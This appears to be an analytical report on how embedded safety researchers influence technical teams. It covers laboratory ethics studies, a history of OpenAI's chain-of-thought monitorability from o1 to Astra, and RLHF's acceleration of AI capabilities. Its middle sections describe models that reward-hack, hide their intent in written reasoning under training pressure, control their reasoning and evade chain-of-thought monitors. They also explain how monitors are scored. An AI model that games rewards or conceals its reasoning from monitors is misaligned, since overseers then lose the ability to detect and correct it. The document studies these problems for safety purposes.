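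There is little evidence on whether the changes lasted. A year and a half after Schuurbiers left, the director of his second laboratory said that some had lasted and others had not. The director thought the ones that lasted were connected with what the graduate student involved wanted from the research. This is one person's recollection, but it agrees with the ferrofluid case. It is also discouraging for a safety measure that only slows an engineer's work, because once the safety researcher leaves, perhaps nobody will have a reason of their own to keep it.

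More recent work has the same weaknesses. Yaddanapudi and colleagues recruited five early-career researchers from a German COVID-19 project, and one dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. The other four completed twelve weekly exercises and answered the same questions before and after. One of them first named project partners and companies as stakeholders, and at the end added anyone in a public space. That may be a real change of outlook, though after twelve weeks of conversation a participant also knows what interests the interviewer. Either way, a broader answer doesn't commit anyone to a different experiment.

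Outside pressure sometimes changes research more than a visiting researcher does. In a discussion of Schuurbiers's work, Wynne attributes an earlier change of direction in research on transgenic organisms (those carrying genes from other species) mainly to public controversy. The controversy ran from about 1996 to 2004, and protesters destroyed scientific field tests. Social scientists took part in a public role, but Wynne doesn't think they were the main cause.

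### How the SynBERC collaboration failed

The STIR visitors were guests who asked about small decisions. The anthropologists Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett had a much more official position at the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), which had its headquarters at Berkeley and which the National Science Foundation began to fund in 2006. Synthetic biology aims to design and build biological parts and organisms much as engineers build machines. One of SynBERC's research divisions, Human Practices, studied the ethics, security and wider consequences of this work.

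*Designing Human Practices* (2012) recounts Rabinow and Bennett's attempt to collaborate with biologists, and its rejection. They wanted to collaborate rather than comment on finished science from outside. They distinguished collaboration, in which biologists and anthropologists work on a shared problem and may change how the other side works, from cooperation, in which each does their own part. They hoped collaboration would alter both biology and anthropology.

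By Rabinow and Bennett's account, the biologists mostly carried on as before. The engineers and the funder had more use for practical help with safety, security and public concerns than for a new theory of how science might contribute to a good life. Rabinow and Bennett thought that treating their work as a service missed its purpose. But an engineer with an experiment to finish could easily find that work abstract and unhelpful. The centre later put a bioengineer, Drew Endy, in charge of Human Practices.

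Rabinow and Bennett blame the failure largely on unequal power and on incentives that gave biologists little reason to change. This is plausible because a biologist's career did not depend on whether the collaboration worked. But they were describing a dispute they had lost, and an engineer might put more weight on how little they offered that a laboratory could use. Both explanations can be true. Their official position got them into the centre's meetings, but it helped little without enough standing among the biologists or an alternative the biologists wanted to try.

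The STIR and SynBERC projects had different goals, so it would be unfair to conclude that only the STIR method works. Rabinow and Bennett wanted to change what the centre thought its research was for, while a STIR study could count a new disposal method as a result. A safety researcher who asks a team to log its model's chain of thought has a task closer to STIR's, while one who asks it to give up its most promising architecture has a task closer to Rabinow and Bennett's.

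### Influence without authority in technology companies

Studies of responsible-AI staff, who try to make a company's AI products fair, safe or accountable, come closer to a safety researcher's conditions than studies of academic laboratories, which don't launch products every few months. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who did such work in industry. Many said their companies acted only after bad publicity or other outside pressure. Company performance metrics often left out this work, so people did it on top of the job their managers judged them on.

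In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed about two dozen technology workers, whom they call "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to persuade colleagues to adopt new practices that their companies endorsed in principle but did not enforce. The interviewees had trouble getting attention when a launch was near. They also struggled to quantify ethical concerns in companies that set numerical goals, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a concern could put their careers at risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group.

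Reorganisations are especially risky for a safety researcher who has influence but no formal power. The researcher may spend six months earning an engineering manager's trust, only for the manager to move to another project.

Some staff make up for their lack of authority by attaching their work to something the company already requires. Deng and colleagues (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners about how people in different jobs work together on AI fairness. Where companies gave little time or reward for this work, people added fairness questions to existing privacy assessments or expressed their concerns in the kinds of metrics engineers already used. They worried that this compromised the work. A privacy form has room for only some of the questions that matter, and a team may improve a fairness score without treating anyone more fairly.

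All three studies rely on what people told interviewers. Responsible-AI staff know how a refusal felt and what reason they were given, but they may not know what the engineers discussed afterwards. They might underestimate their influence if a team later adopted one of their ideas without telling them, or overestimate it if the team had already planned the change. None of the studies tracked a set of product decisions to see how many the staff changed.

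### What carries over to frontier AI teams

The laboratory studies are most relevant to small, early experiments, where one or two engineers may control a test much as the nanotube researcher did and can try a different setting within days. The protocol's questions work just as well for the number of loops in a model as for a catalyst. Asking an engineer what else they considered takes a few minutes and may reveal a default that nobody had examined.

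Safety researchers also have an advantage over most STIR visitors, because many can program and train models. Conley had to learn a laboratory technique before her hosts fully trusted her. A safety researcher can bring a working test of monitorability and show the team its results on last week's model.

The comparison is much weaker for a full-scale training run. Such a run may use a large share of a company's computers, and the people who must agree on its design can include executives who never speak to the embedded researcher. In most of the laboratory examples, the new practice had few drawbacks or improved the research. In the hard AI cases, the safer choice makes a model slower, less capable or later than a rival's. Thirty studies of laboratories that mostly faced no such trade-off can't show how often an embedded researcher would get the safer choice adopted.

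STIR visitors were also supposed to let the people they questioned decide which values mattered. A safety researcher joins a team to get it to do something, such as keep the model's reasoning readable. If the researcher only asks neutral questions, the team may consider monitorability carefully and still decide against it. The STIR studies did not test arguing for a particular outcome, and doing so may make engineers more guarded about what they share.

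Companies could fill part of this gap in the evidence with little extra work. Before a safety researcher reviews a planned experiment, the engineers could record which design they intend to use and how sure they are of it. After the discussion they would record their decision, and three months later someone outside the team could check which design was still in use. If a company had enough small experiments under way, it could randomly choose which ones the researcher reviewed first and compare them with the rest. The comparison would be imperfect because engineers would talk to one another, but it would record what similar teams did without a researcher asking them questions, which STIR did not.

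## How OpenAI kept its models' reasoning readable, and how that weakened, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's reasoning models are a test case from inside an AI company. While the paradigm was new, the company decided not to train the chain of thought to look good, and this became a default. Researchers at rival companies later joined OpenAI staff in asking the whole industry to protect readable reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newest model was nevertheless much harder to monitor. Papers and public statements cover nearly every later stage of this history, but most of what is public about the original decision comes from one of the people who led the research.

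### The decision on o1

Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that a project called "RLSlow" produced the first convincing results in mid-2023, which gave OpenAI's researchers confidence that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines smarter than themselves in their lifetime. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, in September 2024. Safety researchers therefore had a little over a year to influence the paradigm before its release, and could do so only if they knew the project existed.

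The main choice was whether to reward a model only for its result, such as code that passes its tests, or also to grade the reasoning that led there. Suppose a model writes "I'll change the test so that it passes" and then does so. If a grader penalizes that sentence, the model can score better either by leaving the test alone or by changing it without writing the sentence. If nobody grades the reasoning, training gives the model no direct reason to leave the sentence out.

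Pachocki describes leaving the chain of thought alone as OpenAI's main bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. He says this lets people watch only the part of a model's ability that comes from reasoning in writing. It does not reveal any bad tendencies the model can act on without written reasoning.

OpenAI also hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users. Pachocki explains that OpenAI did this to protect the chain of thought from supervision pressure in the long term. If users could read the raw reasoning, some would complain about rude or embarrassing passages, and the obvious remedy would be to train the model not to write them. In a footnote, he says a secondary reason was to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another company's output.

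Pachocki wrote this two years later, three days after OpenAI published evidence that its models were becoming harder to monitor, so he had some reason to stress how much the company had always cared about monitoring. But OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, had already listed the option of monitoring the chain of thought as one reason for hiding it, alongside user experience and competitive advantage. The announcement did not rank the three, so Pachocki's claim that monitoring came first rests on his word. Neither text names the people who proposed the rule or anyone who opposed it.

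OpenAI also had a safety benefit other than monitoring in mind. Its *o1 system card* describes how the model could reason about safety policies before answering, which made it better at refusing dangerous requests and resisting known jailbreaks. A company interested only in that benefit might well have graded the reasoning to make sure the model applied the policies properly.

Hiding the chain of thought was also bad for safety, because researchers outside OpenAI couldn't read it. From then on, they depended largely on the company to tell them how monitorable its models were.

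### How an internal rule became a shared request

Six months after o1's release, OpenAI published experimental support for the rule. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. GPT-4o read the chain of thought of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on coding tasks. This could catch far more cheating than checking only o3-mini's actions and outputs. It was encouraging that a weaker model could do this, since people hope to use the same arrangement on systems more capable than any trusted monitor.

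The researchers also tried penalising the model for "bad thoughts". OpenAI's summary for a wider audience, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), reports that this did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent. Baker and colleagues therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure directly on the chain of thought. Developers give up some benefit by following this advice, which Baker and colleagues called a "monitorability tax".

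It is hard to separate safety staff from research leaders in the paper's author list, which includes Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders. A manager who wanted to start grading chains of thought would have had to argue against a published result that the chief scientist had co-written.

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) extended the request to the whole industry. The paper had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies, along with the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research. It described monitoring as imperfect but promising, and as easy to lose. As Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the paper asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results, and Pachocki was again an author. This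 modest request did not commit any company to a particular architecture, which presumably made it easier for employees of rival companies to sign.

The two lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were not working at a leading developer when they helped turn a company's practice into a public norm. Korbak was at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Both later moved to OpenAI to defend that norm, as did Jasmine Wang, a co-author from the institute.

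By November 2025 Korbak was at OpenAI and explaining in public why the practice worked at all. "We got lucky", according to the summary of Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a recorded talk. Transformers have to write down their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models were bad at keeping information out of it even when someone told them to. Korbak listed four threats to this luck:

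- The reasoning may drift away from legible English.
- Developers may train the chain of thought directly.
- Training on other things, such as final answers, may change it indirectly.
- Developers may move to architectures that do more reasoning internally, without text.

OpenAI's rule against grading the chain of thought dealt with only the second of these.

### Turning the rule into measurements

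In December 2025 OpenAI researchers published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which proposed three kinds of test for how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored. A tester can change something in a task and see whether the chain of thought reveals the effect, check whether it shows the steps the model must have taken, or check whether a monitor can use it to tell if the result has some property, such as having come from cheating. The paper's corresponding author was Bowen Baker, the lead author of the March paper.

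To score the monitor, the researchers multiplied two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but scores $1 \times 0 = 0$. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and a monitor that is right nine times in ten on both kinds of case scores 0.81. A monitor therefore has to tell the two kinds apart to score well, which matters when people have to act on its alarms.

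*Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer chains of thought usually make them more so. Developers can therefore use more computing power to make models easier to monitor. Inc. Russia, a business magazine that covered OpenAI's research, explains that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to oversee but takes more computation to run, which a company answering millions of requests has to pay for every day.

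OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, the post that accompanied the paper, reported researchers' worry that changes in training, data or scale might destroy monitorability. A month later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, made much the same point in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) and recommended that companies develop and publish monitorability evaluations.

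OpenAI also found that it had accidentally broken its own rule by grading chains of thought in some of its training. Its investigation concluded that this was unlikely to have done much damage to monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have felt about the affected models. OpenAI now has a system meant to prevent a repeat. Even when everyone in a company agrees with a rule, code can break it by mistake, so someone needs to check for violations.

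In March 2026, OpenAI and several universities reported encouraging results from tests of chain-of-thought controllability, which is how well a model can alter its written reasoning on request. One task was to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. Low scores are reassuring because a model that can't change its reasoning when told to probably can't disguise it either. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time when the reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, noted the mistake and then used it four more times. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers also seemed to help, cutting controllability by more than a factor of ten in the models studied.

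The reassurance lasted about six months.

### Astra

In early September 2026, OpenAI was reported to have used recurrent depth in its new model, Astra. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI published its own results on 3 September. The monitorability chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than 25 pages long and includes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* quotes the system card's finding that Astra "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

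Controllability had risen sharply. On reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports, Astra followed instructions to modify its chain of thought in 60.9 per cent of cases. The figure was 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. (The March result of 0.3 per cent used longer reasoning, which is harder to control, so it doesn't belong in this comparison.)

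Astra could also do more reasoning without writing it down. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task with no chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20 per cent of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68 per cent.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote before the system card came out that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The reply about depth did not satisfy him or other critics. Hashim reports that some researchers object to any step that weakens monitoring, however small, because they want a norm that no company gives up monitorability for performance. On this view, it hardly matters that Astra loops only a little, because a company that accepts one such trade will find the next easier to justify, and its competitors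 can point to the precedent. Hashim also describes a strong commercial motive for looping, which gets more performance out of a smaller and cheaper model.

The other complaint is that depth is a poor measure of what people were worried about. Pachocki's figure is evidence against the claim that Astra has stopped reasoning in text, but two models of the same depth can differ a lot in what they achieve in one pass. Pachocki made this point a few days later in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". One reason he gave was that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had made models much smarter even without written reasoning. So his figure can be right even if Astra does far more of its thinking without writing it down.

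Pachocki gave two more causes. The first is that models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate out the reasoning they meant to leave unsupervised. The second is that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. He did not list architecture as a cause.

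Pachocki said OpenAI had strived to follow its rule of not supervising the models' reasoning. Apart from the accidental grading, monitorability seems to have fallen mainly because of other changes, which could happen without anyone proposing to abolish the rule.

### What affects monitorability

OpenAI looked at these causes more systematically in a study dated 10 November 2026. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, used two stand-ins for monitorability. One was how much a model could do without a chain of thought, and the other was controllability. They examined four influences on these:

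| Influence | What changes | Effect that the study reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base model predicts text better | More reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Architecture | How data pass through the model | More such reasoning, for some changes |
| Reinforcement learning | Training on rewards after pretraining | Can increase controllability |
| Model-generated data | Training on text that other models wrote | Can increase controllability |

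Wang and colleagues concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as developers scale up to more intelligent systems. This time OpenAI listed architecture among the causes. But the base models were also improving, so the summary findings don't show how much of Astra's decline came from recurrent depth. A safety researcher who had persuaded OpenAI to drop the loops might have prevented most of the decline or only a little of it.

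The result for reinforcement learning contrasts with the March study, in which the same broad kind of training reduced controllability. Both findings can be true, because the models, tasks and amounts of training differed. But a researcher who relied on the March study to advise a team in spring 2026 that more reinforcement learning would help would have given poor advice for some later models.

Both measures are indirect. Inc. Russia notes that in some trials the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor, and that being able to edit a chain of thought is not evidence of an intention to deceive. Still, the measures do seem to be warning signs. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

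Korbak is listed as an author of the November study, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of four advisers. The study found an architectural cause that he had not named in September.

### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November, in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence", Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits to how capable their base models may become until they have better ways to monitor them. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

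Suppose the model reads a text of $N$ tokens and, before each one, gives every possible next token a probability. If $p_t$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}.$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

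The Vanguard USA (2026) reports the log-perplexities that OpenAI published for unseen parts of its internal code. The middle columns below show the perplexity and the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, calculated from these figures assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
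| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been posing |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects |

The steps look small. A fall of 0.06 to 0.08 from 0.76 would reach the range where OpenAI expects the next big change, and that is no larger than the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. But the last column depends on OpenAI's judgement of when an ability became important, and it covers only a few models from one company.

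Pachocki wanted developers to commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported him, but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect. The proposal also did not specify exactly what the milestone was, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

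LessWrong user draganover (2026) collected evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that a better base model consistently leads to a finished model that can do more without a chain of thought. A limit on perplexity might therefore slow the loss of monitorability as well as the growth of dangerous abilities.

On its own, a limit based on perplexity would miss some gains in capability. Pachocki's post acknowledges that companies use different test data and that a chain of thought makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's score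 in 2023 would hardly have affected o1's arrival.

Developers could also get around the ceiling by changing a model's architecture. draganover argues that changes such as looping can let a model do more without written reasoning, beyond the effect of perplexity. If so, two companies could stay under the same ceiling while one of them made its models much harder to monitor. The "other measurements" would therefore have to include something like the tests in the November study. Developers could publish such measurements now, and draganover credits OpenAI with having already published how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of task they can do without a chain of thought.

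### What other developers did

Other companies adopted OpenAI's language about monitorability more fully than its practice. Korbak said in his 2025 talk that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss monitorability in their system cards. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, an audit of the same three developers, found that none disclosed all four of the indicators it looked for: how natural the chain of thought is, how faithful it is to the model's actual reasoning, how well a monitor detects problems using it, and how much doing so improves on other monitoring.

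Google ran a version of OpenAI's March 2025 experiment. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card of Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put pressure on the chain of thought. During the run, the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without that pressure, the share stayed about the same. This supports the OpenAI result with another company's model. Google said the run was not part of any production model, so it is not evidence of how the company trains its products.

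DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did put direct pressure on the chain of thought, but to make it easier to read. An early version of its reasoning model R1 mixed languages. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 reported that the company had added a reward for reasoning in a consistent language, even though this slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek also let users read R1's chain of thought. Yet R1 had the lowest controllability in the March 2026 study, at 0.1 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest, at 36.1 per cent. Whether a company hides the reasoning from users therefore can't be the only thing that affects controllability.

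Developers now face some outside pressure. Constantin reports that under the European Union's code of practice, they file the information the 2025 paper requested with the EU's AI Office. Filing it doesn't oblige a company to keep its models monitorable.

### Who secured the default

The case would be strong evidence for early placement if safety staff had overcome resistance to secure the default. There seems to be no public first-hand account of this from anyone on the safety side for the period before o1's release. The well-documented work came later: the experiments of March 2025, the joint paper, the December tests and the check on accidental grading. This work provided evidence for the rule and a way to notice when it was failing. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was evaluating monitorability during training as well as before release,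 and a model needed a safety review to move to the next stage.

There is better evidence that research leaders wanted the rule themselves. Pachocki writes that they understood the potential of chain-of-thought monitoring "at the same time we developed reasoning models", and the 2024 announcement supports his main point. His name on both 2025 papers shows that he defended the idea before Astra made it a public controversy. But "we" could include safety researchers who explained the idea to him. If so, he may have forgotten their role once he agreed with them, or may think of the idea as shared.

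Astral Codex Ten describes readability as a by-product, and Korbak's remark about luck suggests the same. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that monitorability can arise spontaneously when developers train models on problems with checkable answers. This explains why the reasoning was readable to begin with, since models trained on human writing can already reason in words, but not why OpenAI chose to leave the text alone. DeepSeek's experience with R1 also suggests that good legibility can take some deliberate effort.

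The by-product view is more convincing about how little OpenAI gave up by following the rule in 2024. Models improved quickly when it rewarded only results, and hiding the reasoning also kept it from competitors. Leaders could sincerely value monitorability without having to sacrifice much for it. Recurrent depth changed that by offering better performance from a smaller model, and OpenAI adopted it, if the report is right.

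OpenAI may have used less depth than it could have, and Pachocki in effect replied that it had been cautious. But Astral Codex Ten has another explanation for the small number of loops. Every extra loop uses computation that could have gone to more written reasoning, so a fixed computing budget has a best balance between the two, and OpenAI may have chosen it. Current models also can't reason in endless loops, because they learned to reason from human text, so a company with no interest in safety might have stopped at about the same depth.

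The most likely account combines these. Written reasoning appeared because it made models more capable. Research leaders saw early that it was useful for safety and protected it while doing so required little sacrifice. Safety researchers inside and outside the company later supplied evidence, tests and a public norm. If so, one more safety researcher on the RLSlow team in 2023 would probably have had little effect on the rule about grading, because the people in charge already agreed with it.

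An architecture team in 2025 would have been a better place to join. By then Korbak had publicly named the move to internal reasoning as the most worrying threat, and OpenAI's rule did not cover it. A researcher on that team could have asked for a limit on how much a model may do without written reasoning, and for a review before anyone exceeded it. Having the right people in the company was apparently not enough. Korbak, Balesni and Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026, had been, in Balesni's words, "pushing internally for industry-wide commitments" to preserve monitorability. Korbak wrote that he had been raising his concerns for months. It is unclear from their accounts whether any of them saw Astra's design while the team could still have changed it easily.

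## How safety work can speed up the paradigm it is meant to shape

A safety researcher who fails to change a team's design may still help the team finish it sooner. This is one kind of spillover, in which safety work increases AI capabilities or speeds up their development. Spillover can happen in at least four ways, some of which don't require the researcher to be on the team.

| Route | How it speeds up development | Does it depend on embedding? |
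|---|---|---|
| A safety technique makes the system more useful | Customers pay for the better product, and the company invests the money | No, if the researcher publishes the technique, but an insider can get it into a product sooner |
| A safety finding suggests a better design | Engineers learn why a model works and use that to build a better one | No, if the finding is public; an insider also shares unpublished findings |
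| Safety staff do ordinary engineering | They fix code and prepare data, often to earn their colleagues' respect | Almost entirely |
| The presence of safety staff reassures people | Engineers are more willing to join the company, and investors to fund it | Mostly, though an outside partner can also lend its reputation |

### What would have happened anyway

A safety researcher who joins a team of twenty and does a full share of work on its training code contributes 5 per cent of the team's output, or about five weeks' progress over a two-year project. If the company would otherwise have hired an engineer who was 90 per cent as productive, the team gains only half a per cent, or about four days, from hiring the researcher instead. But if the company created the post only because it wanted a safety researcher, nobody else would have filled it, and the team gains the full five weeks.

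The second calculation gives the counterfactual speed-up, which matters because the harm comes from dangerous capabilities arriving before people are ready for them. A minor contribution that removes a year-long obstacle can do more harm of this kind than a brilliant one that a colleague would have made a week later.

The benefits of safety work should also be judged against what would have happened without it. If someone else would have invented a safety technique two years later, the researcher's contribution is making it available two years earlier. It would be inconsistent to credit the researcher with the whole technique but dismiss its effect on capabilities because someone else would have developed it anyway.

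### From backflips to ChatGPT

The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from the difficulty of writing a numerical reward for a task such as scrambling an egg. If a developer uses a rough approximation, the system may earn a high score without doing what anyone wanted. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI and DeepMind, connected this problem with concerns that AI systems' objectives may be misaligned with human values. They also had a capabilities motive, writing that a solution would "greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL".

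Their solution was the method that developers later used for chat models, with video clips in place of written answers. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second model predicted a reward for every moment of each clip. If the predicted rewards add up to $R_1$ for one clip and $R_2$ for the other, the model's estimate of the chance that the person prefers the first is

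$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If two clips have equal total predicted reward, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50 per cent, and a one-point lead raises a clip's chance to about 73 per cent. People had to keep judging new clips throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced very long rallies.

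A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in wages and the computing cost about $25. Researchers had tried training systems on human preferences before, but this work showed that it was affordable for the systems of the day. The safety result and the capabilities result are the same, because a cheap way to tell a system what people want is also a cheap way to train it for tasks with no obvious score.

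Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3 and called the resulting models InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come only from the text supplied, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent against 41 per cent).

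Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was then "more cost-effective than training larger models", which gave companies a clear commercial reason to adopt a safety technique.

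The researchers also worried about an "alignment tax", a loss of performance elsewhere that makes companies reluctant to use a technique, and found a way to reduce it. This complicates efforts to avoid spillover, because companies most readily adopt techniques that sacrifice little performance or improve the product, and a better product also speeds up development.

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it described as "a sibling model to InstructGPT" (OpenAI, 2022). An outside laboratory could have written the 2017 paper, but InstructGPT was much easier to develop inside OpenAI because it needed GPT-3 itself and used prompts from the company's customers.

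### How much did it speed things up?

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He had wanted to get the basic method working so that researchers could study how it fails and develop something better. Before then, many researchers thought training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in its deeper problems.

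In a footnote he added later, he made what he called a wild guess at how much his work had sped up AI. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, though not one of the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over the period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

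Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* said that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed this in the comments. He thought ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano at first found the figure implausible. He was happier with it once Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so that $10 billion was only 2 to 5 per cent.

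They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Christiano estimated one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at general AI than most investment and because he gave some weight to the possibility of a much worse race. His view implies that RLHF accounts for at least half of that, so it would have brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. This doesn't directly contradict Christiano's estimate of a few days, which covers one person's work rather than the whole technique.

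Much of the disagreement is about what ChatGPT would have been like without RLHF. Christiano thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a convenient assistant and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Habryka thought RLHF gave OpenAI much finer control, especially over the embarrassing remarks that had made earlier chatbots fail.

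According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, OpenAI trained two of its 2022 models differently, using written demonstrations and highly rated samples for text-davinci-002 and RLHF for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen only modest differences between the two models. But commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the underlying data, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF.

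Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023 and which one commenter guessed had not been trained with RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just done the supervised training badly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. InstructGPT is better evidence because the same team trained both it and the purely supervised model it was compared with. People preferred InstructGPT about 73 per cent of the time. That is a substantial gap, but the supervised model had learned from only about 13,000 prompts, and a company without RLHF would have had good reason to collect more.

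Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about when someone else would have developed RLHF. Habryka observed that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory that had built its own RLHF system by the time of ChatGPT, and many of the same people worked there. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka did not accept this as independent evidence, because Schulman was also motivated partly by safety.

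Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He also argued that the harm and the benefits need not come at the same time. His team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, so safety research could benefit immediately, while companies would have developed it themselves by the time it was worth money.

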